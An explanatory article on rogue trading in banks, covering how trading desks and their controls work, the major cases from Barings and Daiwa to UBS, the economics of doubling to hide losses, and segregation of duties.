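# Bank controls against rogue trading and why they keep failing

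## How a trading desk works and what a rogue trader does

Rogue trading is taking positions that a firm has not authorised and hiding them or their results from the firm. A position is any holding that gains or loses value as market prices move. Banks let individual traders open positions worth tens of millions within seconds, because prices would move while each deal waited for a signature. They rely on internal controls to keep traders within agreed bounds. Colleagues who do not trade record each deal and check it with the other side. Others measure positions against limits and test whether the reported profits are real. Many banks also monitor traders' messages and require them to take uninterrupted leave. The historian Richard Roberts, in *Old Money*, dates the first rogue-trading losses to the breakdown of Bretton Woods, the post-war system of fixed exchange rates. Such losses have recurred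 since, and in 1995 one of them destroyed Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old.

### The instruments

Most of the well-known cases involved derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. A future is a contract to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price on a fixed later date, and it trades on an exchange in standard sizes. The two sides of a share-index future settle in cash according to how far the index has moved, instead of delivering shares. A forward is a similar contract made privately between two parties on whatever terms they like, so no exchange holds a record of it. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price. The seller collects a fee and bears the loss if the price moves against them, and for some options that loss has no limit.

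Traders combine these contracts for purposes such as hedging and arbitrage. Hedging means taking a second position that gains when the first one loses, which reduces the total risk. Arbitrage means buying something in one market while selling the same thing at a slightly higher price in another, for a small profit that hardly depends on where prices go next. Nick Leeson, who ran Barings' futures subsidiary in Singapore, had authority for arbitrage between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), his managers thought this low-risk because it left no open position on either exchange. But he was making outright bets on Japanese share and bond prices, and selling options as well. Many rogue traders have invented offsetting positions to make bets like these look like arbitrage, since both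 can involve exactly the same futures and differ only in whether the offsetting position exists.

Two daily routines show the bank how price movements affect the desk's positions. In the first, valuation at market prices, the bank reprices the desk's holdings every evening at that day's prices and books the change as profit or loss, even if the desk has sold nothing. The second involves margin, which is cash that an exchange or broker demands as security against losses on open positions.

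### One trade, from order to report

Suppose a trader expects European shares to rise and buys 1,000 index futures at 3,000 points, where each point is worth €10 per contract. The desk now gains or loses as if it owned €30 million of shares, although it has not paid €30 million.

The front office, the staff who trade and are judged on profit, executes trades. The trader sends the order to the exchange, a seller takes the other side, and a clearing house becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer. From then on, there is an outside record of the deal that the trader cannot edit.

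The trader or an assistant then books the deal by entering the product, price, quantity and counterparty (the other side of the deal) in the bank's systems. There are usually several of these, and their records do not always agree. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) on the Swiss bank UBS, a penalty decision by Britain's financial regulator at the time, describes a desk with separate systems for measuring risk, capturing deals and settling futures. A trade could reach the settlement system on time and the risk system late, and changing a price in the risk system did not change it in the deal-capture system. This matters because the bank's later checks mostly start from what somebody typed at this stage.

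The back office, the staff who confirm, settle and record trades, then takes over. They confirm a trade by getting agreement on its terms directly from the other party, which for a future is the clearing house or the broker who deals with it. They settle it by moving the cash. If the required deposit is 10%, the bank pays €3 million at the start. If the index then closes 2% lower, at 2,940, each contract has lost €600 and the position has lost €600,000, a fifth of the deposit. The back office has to pay that sum in cash at the next margin call.

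Product control is the finance staff who verify a desk's positions, prices, profits and losses. The same evening, they should arrive at the same €600,000 and be able to say what caused it. The middle office, which measures the traders' risk and results and supports the desk day to day, adds this position to the desk's others and compares the total with the desk's limits. The UBS desk's net delta was limited to $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. Net delta is the value of shares that would gain or lose as much as the desk's whole book, after offsetting purchases against sales. The desk lost $2.3 billion, 46 times what the bank would have lost if a $50 million holding had become worthless overnight.

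The last step is reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same trades, positions or cash that should match. Any difference is called a break. Most breaks come from typing errors or delays, and a busy desk produces them every day. Banks divide this work in different ways. At UBS, an Operations Division handled confirmations, reconciliations and the daily reports on cancelled, amended and late trades, while product control was part of the Finance Division.

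### Three lines of defence

Large banks commonly arrange all these checks in three lines of defence, numbered by their distance from the trading. In the FSA's account of UBS, the first line was the desk's supervisors in the front office and the operations staff who verified and settled trades. The second was the finance, risk and compliance divisions. The third was internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their work.

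Each line of defence has a weakness. A desk supervisor can ask about a trade minutes after it happens, but has a stake in the desk's profits. An auditor has no such stake, but may arrive months later and check a sample of old records. Second-line staff rely heavily on records that first-line staff have already entered and tidied, so the three lines do not check the same fact independently. At UBS a junior employee in operations accepted the trader's explanation of one break and cleared it, so product control never learned of it.

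### What counts as rogue trading

Rogue trading is defined by missing authority and concealment, and an authorised bet that fails involves neither. In 2012, Markets Media reported that JPMorgan Chase had announced losses that had reached $5.8 billion on trades by its London office. This was more than twice the UBS loss, but the trades were part of that office's business and the bank knew it was making them. The case is not a clear-cut example, however, because American prosecutors charged two former employees with hiding how much the trades had lost, though they later dropped the charges. Wikipedia's *Rogue trader* also excludes disastrous decisions by senior executives, such as those that led to the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers.

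A rogue trader usually takes risks with the bank's money rather than stealing it, hoping to earn a bonus, build a reputation or keep the job. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international standard for bank capital, divides internal fraud into two categories. "Theft and fraud" includes embezzlement, forgery and bribes. "Unauthorised activity" covers deliberately failing to report transactions, making types of transaction the bank has not approved, and deliberately valuing positions at the wrong price. Jérôme Kerviel, whose trades cost Société Générale €4.9 billion, made no personal financial gain from the fraud, according to Investment Week.

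Criminal courts use their own categories for rogue trading. A London jury convicted Kweku Adoboli, the UBS trader, of two counts of fraud by abuse of position and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting. A Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and unauthorised use of the bank's computers.

Authority is the harder part of the definition to establish, because a bank can have a written limit while everyone on the floor knows that managers tolerate breaches. Some critics doubt that a trader is "rogue" at all if the employer knew about the breaches and ignored them because the trades were making money.

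### The seven main cases

Two of the seven firms below were not strictly banks. Kidder Peabody was an American securities firm and Sumitomo Corporation is a Japanese trading house, but both faced the same control problem as the banks.

| Firm and trader | Period | Product | Duration | Loss | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidder Peabody, Joseph Jett | 1991–94 | US government bonds | About 2½ years | $75 million (plus $264 million of false profits) | An internal review of his growing positions and profits |
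| Barings, Nick Leeson | 1992–95 | Japanese share-index and bond futures, index options | 2½ years | £827 million; £927 million with the cost of closing the positions | Head-office staff queried a gap in the accounts and Leeson fled |
| Daiwa, Toshihide Iguchi | 1984–95 | US government bonds | About 11 years | $1.1 billion | His letter of confession to the bank's president |
| Sumitomo, Yasuo Hamanaka | 1986–96 | Copper | About 10 years | $2.6 billion | Regulators' inquiries into the copper market, then his confession |
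| Allfirst, John Rusnak | 1997–2002 | Currency forwards and options | About 5 years | $691 million | Back-office staff found trades without confirmations |
| Société Générale, Jérôme Kerviel | 2005–08 | European share-index futures | About 2½ years | €4.9 billion | A supposed counterparty did not recognise his trades |
| UBS, Kweku Adoboli | 2011 | Share-index futures | At least 3½ months | $2.3 billion | Staff questioned his trades and he confessed by email |

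Kidder Peabody needs two figures because the false profits there were much larger than the real trading losses. According to the SEC's *Court Enforces Commission's $8.21 Million Disgorgement Order against Orlando Joseph Jett* (2007), a notice from the American securities regulator, Jett exploited an anomaly in the firm's computerised trading records to book about $264 million of profits that did not exist. His actual trading lost $75 million. The firm also paid him $8.21 million in bonuses based on the false profits, and the SEC later ordered him to give up those bonuses. His case fits the definition less neatly than the other six because he deceived the firm more about what his trades had earned than about which trades he had made.

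The other numbers vary in reliability. First reports of a loss often change once the bank has closed the positions and gone through the books. GlobalCapital's *Risk Controls At Fault For FX Losses* gave $750 million for Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, well above the eventual figure. Durations are even less reliable, because the date of the first unauthorised deal often comes from the trader's own account. The investors' site GuruFocus also gives ten years for Sumitomo and eleven for Daiwa. For UBS, the table counts only the period for which the FSA fined the bank, though prosecutors alleged that the misconduct began in 2008.

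Longer concealment did not mean a larger loss. Iguchi lost about $100 million a year on average. Adoboli's losses, averaged over the months the FSA examined, come to more than $650 million a month.

### How often it happens

Seven such cases came to light between 1994 and 2011, about one every two and a half years, and this counts only the most famous. In 2019, Mitsubishi Corporation's Singapore oil-trading subsidiary lost $320 million on crude oil derivatives that a trader had disguised as hedges, according to *Op risk data*, a monthly column in the trade publication Risk.net.

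A proper rate would have to come from the banks' own loss records. The largest collection belongs to ORX, an association whose members pool data on operational losses, meaning losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion, an average of roughly €520,000 each. Total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years. None of these figures shows unauthorised trading separately, and ORX provides its analysis by business line and event type only in a fuller report for members and buyers.

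Older data give a better idea of how uneven such losses are. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses of every kind, worth €59.6 billion, submitted by 119 banks. The twenty largest made up 29.5% of that sum, and Société Générale's loss would equal about 8% of it. With losses this uneven, an annual average is a poor guide to rogue trading. A bank can go decades without a serious case and then lose more in a week than it has lost to all other internal fraud.

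Changes in classification may make European figures on rogue trading harder to extract. The European Banking Authority's *Final Report on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on Operational Risk Losses Mandates* (2025) appears to merge Basel's category of unauthorised activity into broader classes of internal fraud, divided by whether the victim is the bank or someone else. It would also have banks flag losses that arise in trading and sales, so a supervisor could combine the two labels to count rogue trading losses approximately.

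Some cases never enter the data. Banks report fraud to ORX only when an event exceeds €20,000. The Basel Committee's description of unauthorised transactions specifies a monetary loss, so a trader who breaks limits but makes money produces no entry. The Committee also has banks subtract recoveries when they calculate their average losses, which makes a case count for less if the bank got most of its money back.

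Public sources cover even fewer cases, since banks have little reason to announce a loss they can absorb. *ORX News*, the service that compiles the Risk.net column, uses only published information. At Lloyds Banking Group, irregular trades came to light in 2011 in a portfolio that went on to lose tens of millions of pounds, and the bank dismissed the trader responsible. According to Professional Adviser, it was a newspaper that reported the affair, the year after the dismissal. The textbook chapter *Rogue Trading* points out that by the time the press hears of a rogue trader, the loss is usually too big for the bank to hide. Traders whom a colleague caught in the first week are therefore largely missing from the evidence, and in most of the cases that can be studied, several controls had already failed.

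## How a small hidden loss grows

At the end of 1992, Nick Leeson was hiding about £2 million of losses from Barings, which the bank could easily have absorbed. Twenty-six months later he was hiding £827 million, according to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that reproduces tables from the official inquiry. A bank should expect a hidden loss to grow like this, because the trader cannot close the position and report the result without admitting the concealment, and the obvious way out is to win the money back with a larger bet.

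### Doubling

The trader in the earlier example bought 1,000 index futures at 3,000 points and lost €600,000 when the index closed 60 points lower. Suppose the trader hides the loss and buys another 1,000 contracts at 2,940. A 60-point rise would earn €1.2 million on the 2,000 contracts, enough to recover the loss and leave a profit of €600,000. If the index falls another 60 points instead, the hidden loss grows to €1.8 million, and the trader doubles the holding again.

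This is a doubling strategy, in which the bettor doubles the stake after every loss so that a single win recovers all the earlier losses. The table assumes that the index rises or falls by 60 points each day with equal probability, and that the trader runs out of cash after seven more falls.

| Further falls in a row | Hidden loss | Contracts held after doubling | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
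| 0 | €0.6 million | 2,000 | Certain |
| 1 | €1.8 million | 4,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | €4.2 million | 8,000 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | €9.0 million | 16,000 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | €37.8 million | 64,000 | 1 in 32 |
| 7 | €153 million | No cash to continue | 1 in 128 |

In 127 cases out of 128, the trader recovers the loss and ends with a profit of €600,000. In the remaining case, the loss grows to €153 million, 255 times the original. The average result is still a loss of €600,000, the amount the trader began by hiding.

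Someone who got into this position once a week and doubled every time would more likely than not be ruined within two years. Brown and Steenbeek point out in *Doubling* that a doubler earns high and steady returns before the disaster, and that an employer can easily mistake them for skill.

The position is also much larger than the loss. Before the seventh fall, the trader holds 128,000 contracts worth €3.3 billion. If the required deposit is 10%, someone at the bank has to send €330 million, more than four times the trader's losses so far.

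### Why a trader keeps going

Doubling is a pointless risk for the bank, but it can be a sensible one for the trader. Confessing to a hidden loss of €600,000 probably means dismissal, while doubling gives the trader 127 chances in 128 of keeping the job. If it fails, the bank bears almost all of the extra €152 million. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Someone who already faces dismissal has a lot to gain from recovering the money and little more to lose if the loss grows.

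The same reasoning can make a trader accept poor odds. If the daily chance of a rise were 45% instead of 50%, doubling would still succeed more than 98% of the time, but the bank's average loss would nearly triple, to €1.7 million. The argument is weaker where courts punish larger frauds more heavily, though a trader who feels sure of recovering may not think about the punishment.

A firm can gamble for resurrection too. Brown and Steenbeek cite a suggestion by the economists Kane and DeTrask that Barings' managers may have known about Leeson's positions and let him enlarge them as their only chance of avoiding disaster. The official inquiry instead concluded that the managers failed to notice because of poor controls and confusion, according to Hansard (1995), the record of Britain's Parliament.

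A trader may also keep going when doing so no longer serves even their own interests. One possible reason is escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. The psychologist Barry Staw first demonstrated it in 1976, in an experiment with two investment decisions. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which adapts the experiment to test language models, describes how Staw varied whether participants were responsible for the first decision and whether it had turned out well or badly. Participants committed the most money in the second decision when they had made the first one themselves and it had failed. An investor who considered only future returns would not care who had made the first decision.

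Later researchers have had mixed success in repeating this. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists that failure alongside a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, found partial support for Staw.

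There is some evidence on how the effect works when it appears. In two experiments by Schultze and colleagues (2012), people who were responsible for the original decision interpreted later information in a way that favoured reinvesting, and this bias accounted for part of their escalation. A trader who affects prices and has a theory about the market has plenty of room to interpret information this way.

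Staw's participants had no concealed losses and no jobs at stake, so his experiment is only indirect evidence about rogue traders. Gambling for resurrection seems the stronger explanation because it requires no psychological bias. Both explanations support having someone other than the trader decide what happens to a losing position. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this precaution in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found conditional support for it. On a trading desk, however, a manager can only take over a position they know about.

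### How Leeson lost £827 million

Leeson hid his trades in account 88888, which he opened in July 1992, supposedly for correcting minor trading errors. He also controlled the back office in Singapore, so he could keep the account out of most reports. According to Brown and Steenbeek, he recovered every loss until October 1993. In July 1993 he turned a £6 million loss back into a profit, but he was using the hidden account again the following Monday. In a memoir that they quote, he recalled being "increasingly sure that my doubling up and doubling up would pay off".

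The account had lost £23 million by the end of 1993. In 1994 it lost another £185 million, bringing the total to £208 million, while Leeson reported a profit of £28.5 million. Barings had recorded capital of about £350 million, so the Reserve Bank of Australia thought the bank might have survived if someone had discovered the loss then.

The table uses the inquiry's figures in *Not Just One Man* to show what he held at the end of February 1995. The Nikkei 225 is an index of Tokyo share prices, and Euroyen futures are bets on short-term yen interest rates. The futures he reported were supposedly for his authorised arbitrage.

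| Instrument | Contracts reported to Barings | Contracts in the hidden account | Face value of hidden position | What he needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei 225 futures | 30,112 | 61,039 bought | $7 billion | Share prices to rise |
| Japanese government bond futures | 15,940 | 28,034 sold | $19.65 billion | Bond prices to fall |
| Euroyen futures | 601 | 6,845 sold | $350 million | Interest rates to rise |
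| Nikkei 225 options | None | 37,925 calls and 32,967 puts sold | $6.68 billion | Share prices to stay still |

Barings had about $615 million of capital. On these figures, a 9% fall in the Nikkei or a rise of just over 3% in bond prices would have cost more or less all of it.

Most of the options were straddles. To sell a straddle, a trader sells a call (an option to buy) and a put (an option to sell) with the same strike price and expiry date. The trader collects two fees and keeps most of them if the market hardly moves, but a large move either way can cost far more than the fees. Most of Leeson's straddles had strike prices between 18,500 and 20,000, and he sold 34,400 options in November and December 1994 alone. Like doubling, this strategy produces frequent small gains and an occasional huge loss.

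On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe. The Nikkei was then at 19,350, and Leeson's hidden account held no net position in Nikkei futures. Three days later he bought 10,814 contracts. On 23 January the index fell 1,000 points to 17,950. He held 27,158 contracts by 27 January and 60,846 by 22 February.

He could have reduced the risk on his options by selling futures, but he bought futures instead, which increased the risk. *Not Just One Man* leaves open whether he thought the market had overreacted or wanted to push it back up, and both may well be true. The inquiry could not determine his motives, partly because he declined to cooperate.

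The hidden loss grew unevenly after the earthquake. The Reserve Bank notes that at one point in early February, Leeson had recovered everything he had lost since the start of the year. In the last two weeks of the month, all his markets moved against his positions, and a quarter of the eventual gross losses came on a single day. By 27 February the total was £827 million, and closing the positions raised it to £927 million. Brown and Steenbeek cite Singapore's official inspectors, who found that stopping Leeson at the end of January would have limited the loss to about a quarter of its final size. Barings could probably have absorbed a loss of that size.

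### Was he doubling?

Brown and Steenbeek tested whether Leeson's trading followed the doubling pattern. They first looked at total trading in Nikkei futures on the Singapore exchange, where he was one of the largest traders. If he was doubling, volume should have jumped the day after he lost money but not after he made money. They estimated his daily result as the return on Nikkei futures minus the return on Japanese government bond futures.

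They found no significant relationship from July to October 1994. From November 1994 until the collapse, after days when this measure was negative, each further percentage point of loss was associated with about 4,400 more contracts the next day, on a base of roughly 26,000. There was no significant effect after gains. The relationship after losses was weaker but still present once Leeson had gone. They attribute this to the unwinding of his positions, though other traders might also have been reacting to falling prices. They found no sign of doubling in bond futures, although Leeson's bond position had the largest face value.

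Their more direct test used daily records of the hidden account from late January to 24 February 1995. Leeson's net position grew as his cumulative losses grew (significant at the 1% level), and he made only modest sales, when he was ahead. This is better evidence because it concerns his own trades. But it covers only one month, when his position and losses were both rising most of the time, so they might have moved together without one causing the other. Leeson probably enlarged his bets to recover losses, though he did not follow the textbook rule of doubling after each one. His Nikkei position slightly more than doubled in the three and a half weeks after 27 January.

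Leeson also defended his buying as a way to move prices. Brown and Steenbeek found little sign that it worked. Between November and the earthquake, Singapore futures cost on average only half an index point more than the equivalent contracts in Osaka. The gap was 0.7 points between the earthquake and his departure, and still about half a point months after he left.

### A model of the choice to cheat

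After hiding a first loss, a trader may keep doubling the bet to win the money back. *Rogue traders* (Dong, Guasoni and Mayerhofer, 2023) models a trader who may cheat even without a loss to recover. Two traders each manage a share of a firm's capital and receive a fixed fraction of their own final result, so neither has a bonus that rewards gains while ignoring losses. Either can secretly bet all of the firm's capital. The bet usually produces a small gain, which the trader passes off as skill, but occasionally it bankrupts everyone.

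Suppose a firm has €1 billion and one trader manages €100 million of it. A secret bet with a 1% chance of bankrupting the firm is fair if it pays about €10 million the rest of the time. The trader's account receives the whole gain but has only €100 million to lose, so its expected gain is about €10 million and its expected loss is €1 million. If the trader managed the entire €1 billion, the expected gain and loss would both be about €10 million, and anyone averse to risk would refuse the bet.

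Honesty therefore pays above a certain share of the firm's capital. If the other trader never cheats, the threshold is

ŵ = −α(1 − γ) / (γ − α).

Here γ measures the trader's aversion to risk (0 means indifference). α is a negative number that depends on γ, both traders' returns and volatility, how long they expect to stay and how heavily they discount the future. In the paper's base case, each trader earns 10% a year with 20% volatility and expects to stay three years. With γ at 0.5, α is about −2.88 and the threshold is about 43%. If both traders can cheat, the threshold falls to about 38%, since each already faces the risk of bankruptcy from the other's bets. A trader below the threshold cheats just enough to get back to it.

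Taken literally, these figures imply that nearly all traders at large banks would cheat, since hardly any of them manages a third of the bank's capital. The model overstates the temptation partly because it leaves out discovery by colleagues and punishment by courts, so only bankruptcy ends a fraud. The result also depends heavily on γ. As γ approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and fraud disappears, because the trader treats total ruin as infinitely bad. Economists often assume that γ is 1 or higher.

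The direction of the effect is therefore much more useful than the exact percentage. Traders with a small stake have more reason to gamble with other people's money, and Dong and colleagues conclude that banks should not concentrate only on their largest traders. In their model, fraud adds no volatility to a trader's results, so nobody could detect it from those results before the bankruptcy. In their base-case simulations, about 5% of firms went bankrupt before the traders' time was up, more than half of them within three years.

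*Curbing rogue behaviour*, an article on Risk.net, also models a rogue trader as someone who maximises their own expected benefit. It argues that such a trader is not sufficiently restrained by limits based on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding. The doubling example shows one reason. The chance of ruin over the whole run of bets is 0.8%, so a measure that ignores the worst 1% of outcomes would show no loss.

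### Hidden gains and undiscovered recoveries

A rogue trader may keep betting even when he has no loss to recover. At the end of 2007 Jérôme Kerviel was hiding a gain of about €1.5 billion from Société Générale, yet he went on taking large unauthorised positions, and within weeks the bank had lost €4.9 billion. Like a trader hiding a loss, he could not declare the gain and stop without risking his job, because reporting it would have revealed the size of the bets behind it. The *Rogue traders* model allows for cheating without a loss, but traders in the model take credit for their gains, and Kerviel was concealing this one. A bank should therefore treat a hidden position as dangerous even when it is making money.

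The known cases are also misleading about how doubling usually ends. If 128 traders hid the €600,000 loss in the example and doubled, 127 would recover and one would lose €153 million. Only that one would be likely to make the news. If Leeson had stopped for good in July 1993, he might never have become known.

This makes it very hard to estimate how many traders hide losses. In the example, one disaster would imply about 127 successful recoveries, but only 31 if the cash ran out after five further falls instead of seven. Years without a large loss are not much reassurance, because a bank would also have such years while its traders were doubling successfully.

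## Separating those who trade from those who record

A trader can go on doubling a hidden loss only while the bank's records fail to show it, so banks try to keep traders from controlling those records. They call this segregation of duties, dividing a process so that no one person can both carry out a transaction and control its record. *Not Just One Man* compares a trader who settles his own deals to a shop assistant who works the till and also banks the takings, with nobody checking that the two amounts match. Most other controls depend on this one. For example, a position limit is of little use if the trader decides which positions appear in the report.

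### Which duties to keep apart

A trade can involve at least eight duties: executing it, booking it, confirming it, settling it, holding any securities, valuing the position, approving payments and reporting the result to managers. Traders execute trades and often make the first booking, so the bank's protection depends on keeping them from performing the other six duties or changing the booking later.

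The table shows what a dishonest trader could do with each of these. A fictitious trade is an entry in the bank's systems for a deal that no counterparty has agreed to.

| If the trader also controls | The trader could |
|---|---|
| Changes to bookings | Rewrite the price of a real trade, or cancel a fictitious one before anyone checks it |
| Confirmation | Vouch for a fictitious trade, or suppress the confirmation of a real one |
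| Settlement | Complete trades that do not appear in the bank's main books |
| Custody of securities | Sell securities belonging to the bank or its customers and leave them on the records |
| Valuation | Price a losing position so that it shows a profit |
| Payments | Approve the cash that keeps a hidden position open |
| Reporting | Leave an account out of what managers see |

Even when no trader is involved, a clerk who both sends payments and reconciles the bank account can steal money and then explain away the difference. In *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks*, Helfer (1995), then chair of the American deposit insurer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, listed the controls she expected against unauthorised trading. These included separating traders from the staff who account for trades and pay out money, and having people outside the trading operation send and record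 the confirmations.

When traders don't record their own trades, a fraud usually needs a second person. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would take part in one. If the bank paired traders and clerks at random, both would be willing in only one pair in a million. The real odds are worse for the bank, because a trader can choose whom to approach and begin with small favours. An honest clerk may also make the false entry, either because they believe the trader's explanation or because they are afraid to question it.

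### Reporting lines, access rights and small offices

The reporting lines of traders and record-keepers always meet somewhere, if only at the chief executive. If they meet at the head of the desk, a clerk who finds a problem has to take it to someone whose bonus may depend on the profits in question. If they meet much higher up, the clerk is more independent but may work in another building and know little about the trades. One compromise is to assign middle-office assistants to a desk but have them report to a separate operations division. They learn the business, but mostly from the traders they are supposed to check.

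Software can enforce some of this separation. A bank can give each employee separate rights to view, enter, change and approve records, and block anyone from approving their own entries, which is much stronger than a rule that exists only in a manual. At Société Générale, normally only trading assistants entered provisions, which are adjustments to the front-office system's valuation of a position, but the system let traders enter them too. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal investigation report on Jérôme Kerviel, identified at least nine provisions that hid his earnings. The investigators found no sign that he had used anyone else's login without their knowledge, so better password security would probably not have stopped him.

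Banks also need to remove old access rights when people change jobs. Both Leeson and Kerviel had worked in support functions before they became traders. A bank can cancel a trader's old login, but the trader will still know which checks the support staff make and when.

Full separation is expensive in a small or remote office, where three or four people may do everything. The bank can move confirmation and settlement to head office, or have exchanges and brokers send their statements there directly. It can also require a second signature on payments, or bar the office from trading on the bank's own account. Head-office staff may struggle to understand a distant market, but they do not work for the trader.

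According to Helfer, American banks had to maintain controls adequate to the risk in their activities. Risk is a better test for a small office than headcount, which is closer to what Barings' managers used. When internal auditors asked for an experienced person to run the back office in Singapore, the managers replied that such a person would not have enough to do, even with some compliance duties added. A salary of £100,000 would have been less than 0.5% of the profit Leeson reported that year.

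### Leeson's two offices

The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) is the official British account. The Reserve Bank of Australia's summary of it lists the lack of separation in Singapore first among the failings. Leeson was both general manager and head trader there. *Not Just One Man* describes him as having the final say on payments, confirmations, reconciliation statements, accounting entries and position reports, which covers most of the table above.

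Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*, which draws on the report by Singapore's inspectors, dates the opening of account 88888 to 3 July 1992. About five days later, Leeson had a systems consultant remove the account from the daily reports sent electronically to London. The Singapore office's own system listed 88888 as an error account. A compliance officer should investigate every trade in such an account, and senior staff should receive reports on it. The exchange's system listed 88888 as a client account belonging to Barings in London, so someone at the exchange who looked it up would have seen an ordinary customer.

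Leeson did not remove every trace of the account, which still appeared in a file of margin figures sent to London. According to Hansard, nobody there analysed the information. He was more thorough with paper records. *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995) reported, from documents that investigators had prepared for the bank's administrators, that his staff had standing instructions to shred one copy of the account's records and give him the other.

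Leeson's control of the back office also let him manufacture the profits he reported. He used cross trades, in which one member of the exchange is both buyer and seller and matches two of its own accounts at the market price. On 20 January 1995, account 88888 bought 6,984 Nikkei futures at 18,950 from an account that Barings used for authorised arbitrage. In cases like this, he told the settlement staff to split the deal into several smaller ones in the firm's books and change their prices. For this deal, the average price in the books became 19,019. Each index point was worth ¥500 per contract, so the extra 69 points gave the arbitrage account a false profit of about ¥240 million and 88888 a matching loss. Five such deals over seven days moved a net ¥2.2 billion.

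A trader with no power over the back office could have made the same cross trade but could not have rewritten its price afterwards. The clerks who made the false entries worked for Leeson. Others around him also knew more than London did. According to documents obtained by Gleeson and Eisenhammer, traders on the Singapore floor knew that much of the apparently profitable arbitrage was fictional.

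It was unclear who at Barings was responsible for supervising Leeson. The bank used a matrix structure, in which an employee answers to different managers for different aspects of the job, such as the product and the location, so any of Leeson's managers could assume that another was watching him. The Reserve Bank describes the oversight of Leeson as ambiguous and ultimately ineffective, and Hansard records that nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for his activities for the whole of 1994. One explanation, from an unnamed source in the South China Morning Post's *Barings knew of Leeson's trading*, is that the Tokyo office had been supervising Leeson, became uneasy about its ability to control him and asked London to take over. Shale, writing in the magazine Euromoney, also blamed complacency in London and strife between Barings' old merchant bank and its newer securities business.

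In August 1994 Barings' own auditors identified the problem precisely. They called Leeson's control of both offices "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They recommended that he give up four duties:

- supervising the back-office staff
- signing cheques
- approving the reconciliations with the Singapore exchange
- approving the bank reconciliations

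Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told the auditors that Leeson would stop performing these duties immediately. Leeson kept all four, and no senior manager in London checked. Accountancy Age's *JDS reprimands Barings' FD* (2002) reports that a disciplinary tribunal later held that Jones, as a director of the Singapore company, had been ultimately responsible for its internal controls. The external auditor in Singapore described the company's controls as satisfactory for 1994. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that this view was hard to reconcile with the lack of separation.

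Gleeson and Eisenhammer recount that the head of the Singapore office did not accept until around 6 February 1995 that someone else should take over settlements. Barings collapsed less than three weeks later. If the bank had carried out the recommendations promptly, whoever took over the reconciliations in 1994 would have had a good chance of finding account 88888 while Barings could still afford the loss.

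### Daiwa's custody records

A bank that offers custody holds securities for their owners, collects the interest and records who owns what. Toshihide Iguchi ran the custody department at Daiwa's New York branch and was also responsible for the branch's trading in US Treasury bonds. According to a Federal Reserve (1995) notice of charges, which relies heavily on his written confession, he covered his trading losses by selling securities from custody, some belonging to Daiwa and others to its customers. He could also influence the back office, which let him falsify the branch's records to hide the missing securities.

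Suppose Iguchi lost $1 million and sold a customer's bonds to cover it. The customer's statement would still list the bonds, and the trading loss would not appear. But if the bonds paid 6% interest, the customer would still expect $60,000 a year, and that money would have to come from somewhere else. If the customer then wanted to sell the bonds, Iguchi would need the whole $1 million, perhaps from selling another customer's bonds. He could continue as long as he controlled the records and had enough securities left to sell.

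This probably helps explain why Iguchi lasted so much longer than Leeson. Leeson had to keep asking other Barings offices for cash to meet his margin payments, while Iguchi could sell other people's securities held in his own department without asking head office. If someone independent had run custody, he would have needed an accomplice or a forged instruction for each sale.

American examiners noticed that Iguchi ran both trading and custody. The Federal Reserve and New York's state banking regulator criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and again in November 1993. Iguchi and other officials then led them to believe that he no longer ran both operations. Helfer testified that the branch's senior managers told the Federal Reserve in writing that they had separated the two when they had not. In September 1994 the branch showed examiners an organisation chart on which Iguchi was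 responsible only for custody. The officials did not need to know about his losses to lie about the missing control.

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee that "some clues were missed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Some Clues Missed,' Greenspan Says of Daiwa* (1995). The examiners had told Daiwa to take one of the jobs away from Iguchi, but had not focused on whether he might already be using the combination to hide the misuse of customers' funds. Separating the jobs would not have restored the bonds he had already sold. A bank that discovers such a combination should therefore also assume that the existing records may be false, and have someone independent count the securities before the old custodian hands them over.

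### Separate offices, shared boss

Allfirst had different people in its front, middle and back offices. The fullest account of how they were organised is Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), which a law firm and a consultancy wrote in about 30 days after the losses came to light. A senior vice president headed each office, and all three reported to the treasurer, David Cronin. He was therefore responsible for both the profits from John Rusnak's trading and the controls on it, and if the risk control officer found that Rusnak had broken a limit, the report went up to him.

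The traders' side also had influence over the middle office. Senior managers had heard reports of bullying by Bob Ray, who headed the front office, and found Cronin highly protective of him. In March 2001 notes for a conversation with Allfirst's chairman, the executive in charge of risk assessment raised the idea of moving risk control into his own department because of Ray's influence over it. The investigators could not tell whether the conversation took place. Rusnak's fraud came to light about eleven months after the notes were made.

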